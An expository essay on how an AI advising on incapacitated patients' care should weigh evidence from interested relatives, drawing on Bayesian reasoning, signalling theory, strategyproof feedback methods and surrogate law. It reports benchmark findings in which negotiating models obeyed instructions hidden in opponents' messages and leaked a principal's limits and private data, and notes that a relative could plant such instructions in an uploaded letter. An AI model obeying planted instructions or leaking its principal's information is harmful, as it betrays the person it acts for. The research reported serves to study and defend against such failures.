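*Clear and convincing* is a standard of proof, which sets how sure a judge must be. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely than not, but Missouri required the higher standard before Nancy Cruzan's parents could stop her tube feeding. Judges don't usually put a number on it, but by the same reasoning as the ventilator calculation, a 50% threshold treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad, while a 90% threshold treats wrongly accepting it as nine times as bad.

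An AI should decide how much evidence it needs based on the harm each possible mistake would do, and consider who the witness is only when weighing the testimony. If it discounted an heir's account because he stood to inherit, and then also required more evidence for the same reason, it would count his motive twice.

### Three statements about the man on the ventilator

The man with severe pneumonia had a 0.70 chance of refusing long-term ventilation, and his doctors needed more than 0.75 to withhold it. Suppose they now hear from an old friend with nothing to gain, or from his brother, who will inherit his house. For each statement, the AI has to estimate how likely the witness would be to make it if it were true and how likely if it were false. These numbers are illustrative, and each row starts again from 0.70:

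| Statement | Chance of hearing it if he would refuse | Chance of hearing it if he would accept | Likelihood ratio | New probability that he would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend: "He would refuse" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Brother: "He would refuse" | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Brother: "He would accept" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

A probability of exactly 0.70 means odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33 to 1, so the arithmetic is:

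- **Friend says refuse:** 2.33 × 4.5 = 10.5, and 10.5 ÷ 11.5 = 0.91.
- **Brother says refuse:** 2.33 × 1.15 = 2.68, and 2.68 ÷ 3.68 = 0.73.
- **Brother says accept:** 2.33 × 0.133 = 0.31, and 0.31 ÷ 1.31 = 0.24.

The friend's statement takes the probability well past the threshold. The brother's identical words leave it just short, because he would probably have said them anyway. Before he speaks, the AI should expect him to say "refuse" about 94% of the time, so it learns little when he does. If he says "accept", he is arguing against his own inheritance, and his word is worth almost as much as the friend's would be. (If the friend said "accept", the probability would fall to 0.23.)

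A judge applying New York's rule would exclude the brother's claim that the patient would refuse, but could admit his testimony to the opposite. Excluding the claim is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is nearly right with these numbers but would be badly wrong for a more honest heir. If the brother would say "refuse" in only half the cases where the patient would not refuse, his statement would raise the probability that the patient would refuse to 0.82, and excluding it would change the decision.

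The calculation also works only if each witness reports something new. If the friend is only remembering the patient's remark about his neighbour's ventilator, the AI has already counted that remark.

A stake in the outcome can be a reason to trust a witness. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) models a speaker who cares about both his own reward and the listener's. In two experiments with 626 and 555 Americans, people discounted advice when a selfish adviser profited from it, but less so when they thought the adviser cared about them. When adviser and listener shared the pay-off, larger incentives increased trust. A wife who will live with the results of her husband's treatment shares some of his interests, while his brother's interest in the house is separate from anything the patient wants.

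### When talk is free

The table assumes the brother is honest, but what he says may depend on how he expects the doctors to react. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

For example, suppose the brother knows how many weeks of ventilation the patient would accept, and the doctors will set a limit based on what he says. The doctors think anything from 0 to 40 weeks is equally likely. They want to match the patient's wish, and the brother wants a limit four weeks shorter. For each side, the harm rises with the square of the difference between the limit set and the limit that side wants.

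If the doctors believed any number he gave, he would subtract four weeks. If they then added four weeks back, he would subtract eight. So he can't credibly give an exact number, but he can credibly say whether the true figure is below or above 28 weeks. The doctors will then set the limit at the middle of the range he names, 14 or 34 weeks. He has no reason to lie about which side of 28 the figure falls on, because if it were exactly 28 he would want 24, which is ten weeks from either limit.

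If the witness wanted a limit one week shorter than the patient did, he could credibly distinguish up to four ranges. If he wanted it ten or more weeks shorter, the doctors would learn nothing from what he said.

Sobel and Crawford proved that messages always divide the possibilities into ranges like this, and that the receiver does better on average as the two sides' preferences become more alike. The second result needs further technical assumptions, and it needs both sides to settle on the most informative way of talking available to them. The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) stresses the assumption that the message itself doesn't affect anyone's pay-off. In the model, telling a lie carries no penalty, and nobody can check it.

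A brother who wanted treatment to stop, regardless of the patient's wishes, would always answer "refuse" to a yes-or-no question, so his answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The table's ratio of 1.15 is based on the assumption that some brothers in his position would tell the truth against their own interests.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three reasons a sender might not lie: a penalty if someone checks, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying. In its model, these let the receiver learn more, but most senders still exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts what they say, so even an exactly truthful report would be taken for an exaggeration.

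If families learn that a hospital's AI discounts every heir's testimony, an honest brother has a reason to overstate his case. Making lies riskier would be better than increasing the discount. The AI could ask when the patient expressed the wish, who else was there and what prompted it, and a doctor could then phone someone who was present.

### When silence is evidence

Documents are different because a witness can hide them but can't fake them. Suppose the doctors know that the patient wrote to his brother about ventilators, and that the brother wants treatment to stop. If the patient had refused ventilation in the letter, the brother would produce it. If he doesn't, the letter probably contains no refusal.

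The same reasoning works when there are many possible letters. The holder of the most favourable one will show it. Silence then means that the letter is at best the second most favourable, so the holder of that one should show it too, and so on. Kartik notes that when interests conflict sharply, models with checkable evidence predict that all the information is revealed, while cheap-talk models predict that none is.

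Doctors can rarely be sure that a letter exists, which makes silence much weaker evidence. Suppose any letter would state the patient's real wish, and the brother would show it only if it said "refuse". If the patient would accept ventilation, the brother is certain to be silent. If the patient would refuse it, he is silent only when there is no letter. Starting again from 0.70:

| Chance that a letter exists | Likelihood ratio of silence | New probability that he would refuse |
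|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An AI should therefore find out what records exist before it draws conclusions from a lack of them. It should also ask for them, because a brother who has never been asked for a letter may not realise that it matters.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can rely on biased people who supply checkable information. One biased source may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the subject and what the source wants. Otherwise, consulting several doesn't generally solve the problem, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. The widow's children are opposed on the feeding tube, so each has a reason to find the letter the other would hide. Neither has much reason to produce a letter saying that she wanted her house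 sold to pay for her care.

People are often less suspicious of missing information than disclosure theory predicts. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. A family making such a decision once gets no such feedback, so an AI could help by listing the records it would expect to see but hasn't.

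### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The brother's 0.85 is a guess about his character. If it were 0.75 instead, his statement would raise the probability to 0.753 and the doctors would withhold ventilation. Nobody can measure his honesty that precisely from a conversation in a hospital corridor. The AI should show its answer for a range of plausible values. If some of those answers fall above the threshold and others below it, the AI should say that the brother's evidence isn't enough to decide.

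Witnesses also talk to each other. Suppose a second brother, who also inherits, says that the patient would refuse. If the AI treats the two accounts as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.15 twice and reaches a probability of about 0.76, just over the threshold. If the brothers agreed on what to say on the way to the hospital, the second account adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.73. Speaking to relatives separately helps only if they haven't already spoken to each other. Otherwise, the AI should ask each what they personally saw or heard.

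Discounting everyone with a stake would also discard evidence from many of the people who know the patient best. Suppose a patient's sister has looked after him for years and will inherit his savings. She would say that he would refuse treatment 95% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A neighbour with nothing to gain barely knows him and is mostly guessing, so her figures are 60% and 50%. If the probability that he would refuse was 0.70 beforehand, the sister's statement would raise it to 0.85, and the neighbour's only to 0.74.

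An AI could get these judgements wrong even if its designers got the formula right. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that in short, tidy scenarios, language models discounted advice from people who stood to gain much as humans do. The correlation with human answers was above 0.9 for models without extended reasoning, but reasoning models were less consistent. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube, the correlation between the models' conclusions and those of a rational listener was below 0.2. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped substantially. A family meeting is messy, so it is closer to the YouTube transcripts than to the short scenarios.

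Newer models have a related weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on tasks such as avoiding online scams, with advice from another model. Harmful advice cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. When asked to rate the advised actions, the models could generally tell good advice from bad, but they often didn't use that judgement during the tasks. The study used only 24 tasks. The adviser also knew the right answer to each, so real relatives may be less persuasive.

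Robinson and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance with software that made the judgement explicit. It had the model score each piece of advice, used the scores to update an estimate of the adviser's reliability, and weighed that against how well the model did alone. A hospital could similarly have its AI record, before the brother speaks, how likely he would be to make each claim if it were true and if it were false. This would make it harder for the AI to revise its opinion of him after hearing a moving story.

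### Learning from people who know the rules

Computer scientists face the same problem when they train AI on people's ratings, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. A way of combining answers is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

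Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that existing methods let a rater gain by misreporting his preferences. In one of their examples, two raters judge two options. Option A is worth 0.5 to each rater, while option B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. An AI that maximises the total picks A, which scores 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing to him, A's total falls to 0.5 and the AI picks B, which gives him 0.75 instead of 0.5.

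In the worst case, one rater who misreports their preferences for gain can ruin the result almost completely. Strategyproof methods, which ensure that no rater gains by lying, can also produce poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any such method with *k* raters can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable total benefit to the raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

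One proposed compromise uses the median, the middle value when the reports are put in order. Someone whose report is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating further. The method also allows for uncertainty about each rater's values. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning raters can gain little by misreporting, if those values fit a simple linear form and the data cover the possible policies well. It approaches the best result as raters and data increase. But at a bedside, three or four relatives each speak once, so there is little data, and if most of them are heirs, the median report is an heir's.

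*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies another option, *random dictatorship*, which picks one participant by lot and follows that person's preferences. Under this rule, nobody gains by lying about what they want. But a patient's representative needs to find out what the patient wants, and following a randomly chosen relative's preferences would serve the relative instead.

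Rewarding accuracy comes closer to what a representative needs. In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a platform asks drivers about traffic, later checks their answers against road sensors, and gives more weight to those who were right. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by telling the truth, and that the platform's average loss from not knowing the best driver at the start shrinks towards zero, which it doesn't under a median rule. The guarantee allows for some errors in the checking, but the truth must still come out afterwards.

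We may never learn what the man on the ventilator wanted. The method could suit professional guardians better, since they speak for many people, some of whom recover enough to say whether the guardian was right. A brother usually gives this kind of evidence only once, so he has no record to weigh.

Economists have also designed payments for cases in which nobody can check the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes *peer prediction*, which includes rewarding people according to how their answers relate to other people's. It is a poor fit for families because no payment a hospital could decently offer would outweigh the prospect of gaining a house, and relatives who confer can agree on an answer.

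Even honest witnesses can mislead an AI if somebody chooses what to ask them. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) let a simulated organiser use people's past judgements, and nothing else, to decide who would judge which items. Everyone answered truthfully, and neither the workload per person nor the number of people judging each item changed. In a test on rating hazards in videos, the organiser could push the trained model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. In four tests on chatbot safety, the share of answers the model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one and by 5 to 9 in the others, though one of the smaller rises could have been chance.

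A hospital could do this without meaning to. If a doctor asks the daughter how her mother felt about dependence and the son how much she loved her grandchildren, both may answer honestly, but the doctor's choice of questions will still shape the result. Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap in the video test by fixing some of the assignments in advance with a rule that ignored people's past judgements. Because the hospital has only a few witnesses, it can go further by writing the questions before it knows what anyone thinks and asking everyone all of them.

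## What may an AI do when it disagrees with the proxy?

Suppose the widow's daughter is on a long flight, so for a day the son is his mother's only surrogate. He asks for the feeding tube. The hospital's model still estimates a 70% chance that she would refuse it, and it has found the note about the nursing home, which he hasn't mentioned. The hospital could have the model report this only to the son, report it to the doctors as well, or decide whether she gets the tube.

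The model and the son can disagree about her wishes and still favour the same decision. If her doctors use the same threshold as for the man on the ventilator, they should feed her unless they are more than 75% sure that she would refuse. An estimate of 70% from the model contradicts the son's view of what she would probably say, but both favour feeding her for now. An AI should object when the evidence against a proxy's choice is strong enough to change the decision, or when the proxy keeps evidence from the doctors.

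### Advising, informing the doctors, or deciding

Private advice leaves the son in charge. It is quick and cheap, needs no change in the law, and lets an honest relative reconsider without being accused in front of the doctors. But a self-interested son can ignore the advice, and nobody else will know he received it. He also learns which evidence he has to explain away. Even well-meaning surrogates may not use good advice. In Thiha and colleagues' small trial, surrogates remained less accurate than the software after seeing its predictions.

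Alternatively, the AI could send an independent statement of its evidence to the doctors, or to a court if one is involved, and give the son a copy. He would keep his authority but could no longer control what the doctors hear. The doctors could act on the statement under existing rules. The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 model act lets a clinician pass over a default surrogate whom the clinician reasonably judges unwilling or unable to follow the patient's known wishes. When several children disagree, the clinician counts only the views of those who seem to be meeting their duty to follow those wishes.

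Busy doctors might treat the 70% as final, in which case the AI would in effect be making the decision. A hospital that dislikes a family's demands could also use the statement as a pretext for turning to a more agreeable relative.

Letting an AI decide is easiest to justify when a patient has no relatives, or only relatives who stand to gain, and her doctors would otherwise guess. If the model predicts patients' wishes more accurately than anyone available, letting someone overrule it will give some patients treatment they would have refused. The justification is stronger if the patient chose this arrangement while she was well.

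Nobody has shown that a model's accuracy on hypothetical illnesses carries over to real ones. A fault in a widely used model could also harm thousands of patients, whereas a mistaken relative harms one. A judge can question a guardian under oath and order him to repay what he took, but these threats would not deter software.

A reasonable rule would be for the AI to start by advising the son privately, and to send the doctors a statement if he withholds relevant evidence from them or asks for something irreversible. It should send them a signed directive immediately. Under the model act, a patient can sue anyone who conceals her directive to frustrate it, for a suggested minimum of $25,000. Suing over the decision itself is much harder, because the act protects a surrogate who tried in good faith to follow her wishes, even if the decision was unreasonable. An objection is therefore unlikely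 to be of much use unless it comes before the treatment decision.

### Must a representative be a human being?

The model act's age rule for agents and default surrogates excludes an AI, and the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps that rule. Nebraska's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires an agent to be "a natural person". An AI can't be a guardian either, but where state law allows corporate guardians, a court could appoint a company that uses software for most of its work.

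English law draws a similar line. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, only an individual aged 18 or over can make health and welfare decisions as an attorney or court-appointed deputy, while either such an individual or a trust corporation can manage property and money. Such a corporation could therefore use AI to manage the widow's savings, but it could not hold the power to refuse her feeding tube.

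Some American legislators want an explicit ban. Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company (Evans, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The marriage clause matters here because spouses rank near the top of the list of default surrogates. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the sponsor wants to prevent AI from holding power of attorney or making medical decisions for someone else. The bill would also declare that an AI system is not a person (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025), which would rule it out as a guardian. In April 2026 the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page still listed the bill as in committee.

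The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a 2026 committee bill, would also deny AI legal personhood, though it doesn't mention health-care agents or guardians. It would make whoever deploys or uses an AI responsible for harm caused by its recommendations, even if the system is called "aligned". For a hospital, that clause would probably matter more than the ban on personhood, because it applies even when the AI only gives advice.

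Neither bill would stop a human agent from signing whatever the software recommends. The model act requires surrogates to use reasonable care, so an agent who never looked at the evidence would arguably breach that duty, but the breach would be hard to prove. Few rules deal specifically with AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one government framework dedicated to them, which Singapore published in January 2026.

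Patients can still give an AI a formal role in these decisions. Under the model act, a person may leave instructions on how others should make her health-care decisions, and her agent must follow them. The widow could have told her daughter to consult an AI and show her brother the result. It is less clear that the widow could have ordered her daughter to obey the AI, since the act reserves the decision for a human being.

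### What an agent owes the person it acts for

Human agents have legal duties to the person they act for, whom lawyers call the *principal*. Five of these duties are a useful starting point for an AI:

| Duty | In a negotiation | For the widow's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never accept terms worse than the principal's limit | Put her wishes before those of her children and the hospital |
| Obedience | Make commitments only within the authority given | Follow her instructions without stretching them |
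| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's limit and private facts secret | Disclose only what bears on the decision |
| Candour | Make no false claims, and report offers accurately | Show evidence against its estimate as well as for it |
| Diligence | Pursue other remedies if the opponent stonewalls | Ask for missing records and request a review |

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses these duties to test AI models that negotiate refunds, medical bills, rents and sales. Liu created 252 situations and ran each with seven kinds of opponent, including one who cooperates and one who invents a deadline. The opponents and a simulated principal, who answers when the model asks for permission, all follow fixed rules. To pass, a model must reach the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu measures some aspects of candour and diligence separately.

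The 17 models passed between 6% and 75% of the 1,435 scenarios in the final test. A simple rule-based program passed 92%, though Liu wrote it with some inside knowledge of how the scenarios worked. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and made unauthorised agreements or shared protected documents in 2% to 23%.

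Some opponents hid instructions in their messages, and the models followed them in 5 to 57% of cases. One message was disguised as an automated compliance check and asked for a customer's passport number and home address, and a Gemma model supplied both. A relative could put a similar instruction in a letter he uploads to a hospital's AI.

Liu tested open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters and turned extended reasoning off or down, so the leading commercial models may do much better. The scenarios also involved bargaining, where secrecy is worth money, whereas openness about the evidence usually helps a patient at the bedside. When the rule-based program added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, its share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero.

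Two of the results still apply to hospitals. First, a good outcome didn't show that a model had behaved properly, so a hospital would need to check what its AI did as well as what it recommended. Second, when Liu gave one model stricter instructions from Li and Shi's loyalty test, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%.

### Obeying someone who cannot answer

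In Liu's test, a model that is unsure of its authority can ask the principal, but the widow can't reply. Agency law traditionally ends an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity, unless they signed a *durable* power of attorney, which is meant to survive that loss. So an AI that paid the widow's bills and booked her trains doesn't become her medical representative when she has a stroke, however well it knows her.

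If she did authorise an AI to speak for her, it should follow her instructions where they apply and interpret them in light of the reasons she gave. Suppose she refused a permanent feeding tube because she dreaded years in a nursing home. The AI should press her doctors to honour that refusal. If she left no instruction about a three-week trial of a tube, the AI can report the evidence and ask a human with authority to decide. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would want as an order from her, because it could then give itself any power it predicted she would approve of.

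Some patients without capacity can still object. Under the model act, a patient may dispute the finding that she lacks capacity, and a second clinician can usually confirm it. But if she is asking for life-sustaining treatment and someone wants to use the finding to withhold it, a court has to rule on her capacity. An AI acting on a patient's earlier refusal of treatment should follow the same rule and call for a human as soon as she asks to be kept alive.

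### How people check proxies now

Disputes in American hospitals often go first to the hospital's ethics committee. One or more members read the medical record, talk to the family and the staff, and bring them together to look for agreement. If that fails, the committee usually gives nonbinding advice. *Surrogate Selection* (Pope, 2010) reports that families and doctors resolve most disputes over treatment by talking further. It describes Texas as an exception, because doctors there can refuse life-sustaining treatment with legal immunity if the committee agrees that the treatment is inappropriate. Because the committee belongs to the hospital, it can more easily notice a relative's conflict of interest than the hospital's own.

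England's independent mental capacity advocates, who act for patients with no suitable relative or friend to consult, follow a more definite procedure:

1. The advocate meets the patient in private if possible, reads the relevant records and talks to people who know her.
2. The advocate works out what she would probably want, looks at the alternatives and may seek another medical opinion.
3. The advocate writes a report, which the decision-maker must take into account.
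4. If the advocate disagrees with the decision, he or she can challenge it, if necessary in the Court of Protection.

The widow would not normally get an advocate, because she has two children who can be consulted. An AI that reported independently could be most useful to patients like her, whose relatives know them well but all stand to inherit.

When a case reaches court, the judge can appoint someone to represent the patient. In its commentary on the model act, the Uniform Law Commission distinguishes a lawyer, who argues for what the patient wants, from a *guardian ad litem*, who advises the court on her best interests. A hospital that sets up an AI advocate would have to choose one of these roles, since the same AI could not argue wholeheartedly for both her wishes and her best interests when they conflict.

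People who manage someone else's money are usually required to account for it. An American guardian typically lists the person's assets at the start and then reports income and spending to the court, often every year. English deputies report to the Public Guardian. An AI could keep a similar record for a medical decision, noting who supplied each document, what each relative asked, which estimates they received and who changed any settings. A reviewer could then use it to check the conversation.

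### Why removing a surrogate is difficult

As a last resort, a court can replace the surrogate. Pope describes a New York case in which Ianthe Livadas demanded aggressive treatment for her mother, against her mother's advance directive, and a judge appointed a charity as guardian instead. In Arizona, Rebecca Ramirez had doctors remove her husband's feeding tube nine days after a car crash. The couple had been arguing heatedly just before the crash. A judge appointed an independent guardian, tube feeding resumed, and the husband later left hospital.

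Ontario has a faster route. A doctor who thinks a surrogate is ignoring the rules can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, whose panel includes a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a member of the public. The panel asks whether the patient expressed a wish that applies to her present condition. If she didn't, it considers her best interests and can direct the surrogate to consent. In a 2009 case about an 85-year-old woman on a ventilator, the panel gave the surrogate about 48 hours to comply. If a surrogate refuses, authority passes to the next person on the list.

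Pope supports replacing unfaithful surrogates but argues that attempts to do so often fail, because the hospital must show that the surrogate is departing from the patient's wishes and there is little evidence of what the patient wanted. In 2006, a doctor asked a Michigan court to let him withdraw a ventilator and feeding tube from Hazel Wagner, who was 97 and had dementia and kidney failure. She had left no instructions, so the judge deferred to her surrogate, who wanted treatment to continue.

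An AI's record could help in such cases if it contained the patient's own dated words. Livadas's daughter argued that her mother had signed many legal papers on the same day as her living will and had probably given it little thought. A recording of the mother explaining her choice to an AI might have shown whether that was true. Such a record could also protect a surrogate who is faithfully representing the patient. Pope notes that many disputes involve religious families, and a patient's own account of her faith would show that her son was not imposing his own beliefs on her.

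A predicted probability would help much less. If the widow's model gives a 70% chance that she would refuse the tube, her son may still be right to ask for it, so the number alone doesn't show that he is being disloyal. She may also have given him some discretion. Pope cites research in which most terminally ill patients preferred their surrogate's decision even if it contradicted their living will.

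Judges and panels would still have to interpret a good record. Yvette Casimiro's directive clearly called for doctors to stop life support, but a New York judge doubted that she had understood its implications and left her surrogates in place. In Ontario, Mary Grover had recently told her nursing home that she wanted full resuscitation when she had a severe brainstem stroke. The board decided that this wish didn't cover her new condition and replaced her eldest daughter as surrogate. Before the stroke, an AI could have asked Grover whether her answer would change if she were paralysed and on a ventilator.

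A larger record would also give hospitals more to search. Most of Pope's cases involve doctors who want to stop treatment that a surrogate demands. If an AI stored thousands of conversations, a hospital could probably find a gloomy remark by almost any patient and use it against the surrogate. The hospital should have to disclose everything the patient said on the subject, including remarks that support the surrogate.

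### Seven safeguards

No single rule protects an AI from everyone who might want to influence it. These safeguards deal with different forms of proxy capture:

| Safeguard | Capture it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person authorises the AI in advance and defines its role | A relative or hospital brings in an AI for its own purposes | She may sign a form the hospital wrote |
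| An outside body stores a dated copy of her records before she loses capacity | A relative adds, removes or selects records | The copy may be out of date |
| The AI shows the source of every claim | A relative passes off his own claim as hers | A genuine quotation can mislead out of context |
| One body pays for the AI and another instructs it | A hospital or insurer configures it to save money | Whoever pays can cancel the contract |
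| The AI states its uncertainty and who set the threshold | A manager changes the recommendation without changing the estimate | Families may remember only one number |
| The AI prefers steps that people can undo | A proxy rushes through a final decision | Another proxy may gain from delay |
| A human body hears disputes | The AI favours its maker, its buyer or the relative using it | The body may depend on the hospital |

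An advance authorisation should also name a human representative, because an AI adviser is of little use if nobody has authority to act on its advice. In November 2026, researchers quoted in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* urged adults to appoint a medical decision-maker, especially in states such as Michigan, where the law doesn't provide one automatically.

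The widow's case lacks some safeguards that must be set up in advance. She never authorised an AI, so the hospital's model can advise the people deciding for her but shouldn't claim to speak for her. No outside body stored her records either. But the note about the nursing home dates from before the stroke, and neither child wrote it. The AI should show the whole note to the doctors and the son now, and to the daughter when she lands, so they can all see that it doesn't mention feeding tubes.

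The hospital pays for the model and instructs it. Her doctors should tell the children this, along with who chose the 75% threshold and how accurate the model has been for other patients. They should also give a range instead of just 70%. A range of 55% to 80%, for example, would include the threshold.

Because the evidence is so uncertain, her doctors could feed her through a thin tube in her nose, which is common in the first weeks after a stroke, and review the decision after three weeks. By then they would know more about her prognosis, and the family would have had time to look for letters. Agreeing on a date matters because the son keeps his home while his mother is alive, so an open-ended delay would favour him. At the review, everyone should decide as if the tube were not already in place. Otherwise, a temporary measure could last for years because nobody wanted to be the one to stop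 it.

If the children still disagree, the doctors should take the dispute to the ethics committee and then, if necessary, to court. Both should receive the AI's evidence and its log. The son's interest in his home is not enough reason to exclude him. Pope argues that the test is how far such an interest affects a relative's decisions. If the son accepts the review date and helps to search for her letters, the doctors have little reason to think his home is affecting his decisions. If he opposes any review and hides the letters, they have much better grounds for discounting his view.

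### Cost, delay, privacy and suspicion

These safeguards would take up staff time and affect many families who had done nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI checks 1,000 families, 50 of whom are misrepresenting the patient. It flags 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 honest families, so about 70% of the 135 flagged families are honest. If each review takes three hours, the hospital spends 405 hours to find 40 real cases, or about ten hours for each. That would be a good use of time if it spared patients months of unwanted treatment, but nobody has measured these error rates.

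Some decisions can't wait for a review. If a patient is bleeding heavily, her doctors need to know within minutes whether she signed a refusal of blood, and an AI can help by finding the document. A long statement about her daughter's finances would only delay them. Even in less urgent cases, delay keeps a patient on treatment she may not want, so both the family and the reviewing body need deadlines.

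Storing records in advance means collecting private information about healthy people, most of whom will not need an AI representative for years, if ever. Under the model act, a surrogate can normally see a patient's medical information only after the patient loses capacity, unless the patient allowed it earlier. The outside body could likewise keep her records sealed until then. Even with this limit, an AI might learn from the records that she was afraid of her son. Telling the whole family could humiliate both of them, but keeping quiet could leave her in danger, so the AI should tell an independent advocate who can investigate discreetly.

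The harm to honest families is harder to prevent. A man whose mother is dying may never forgive a hospital that asks whether he wants her house, and he may stop volunteering what he remembers about her. The hospital can reduce the offence by asking every family the same questions, explaining why, and letting relatives read and respond to anything the AI tells the doctors about them. The widow's daughter should get the same questions as her brother, even though the model's estimate supports her position, because she would inherit more if her mother died soon.
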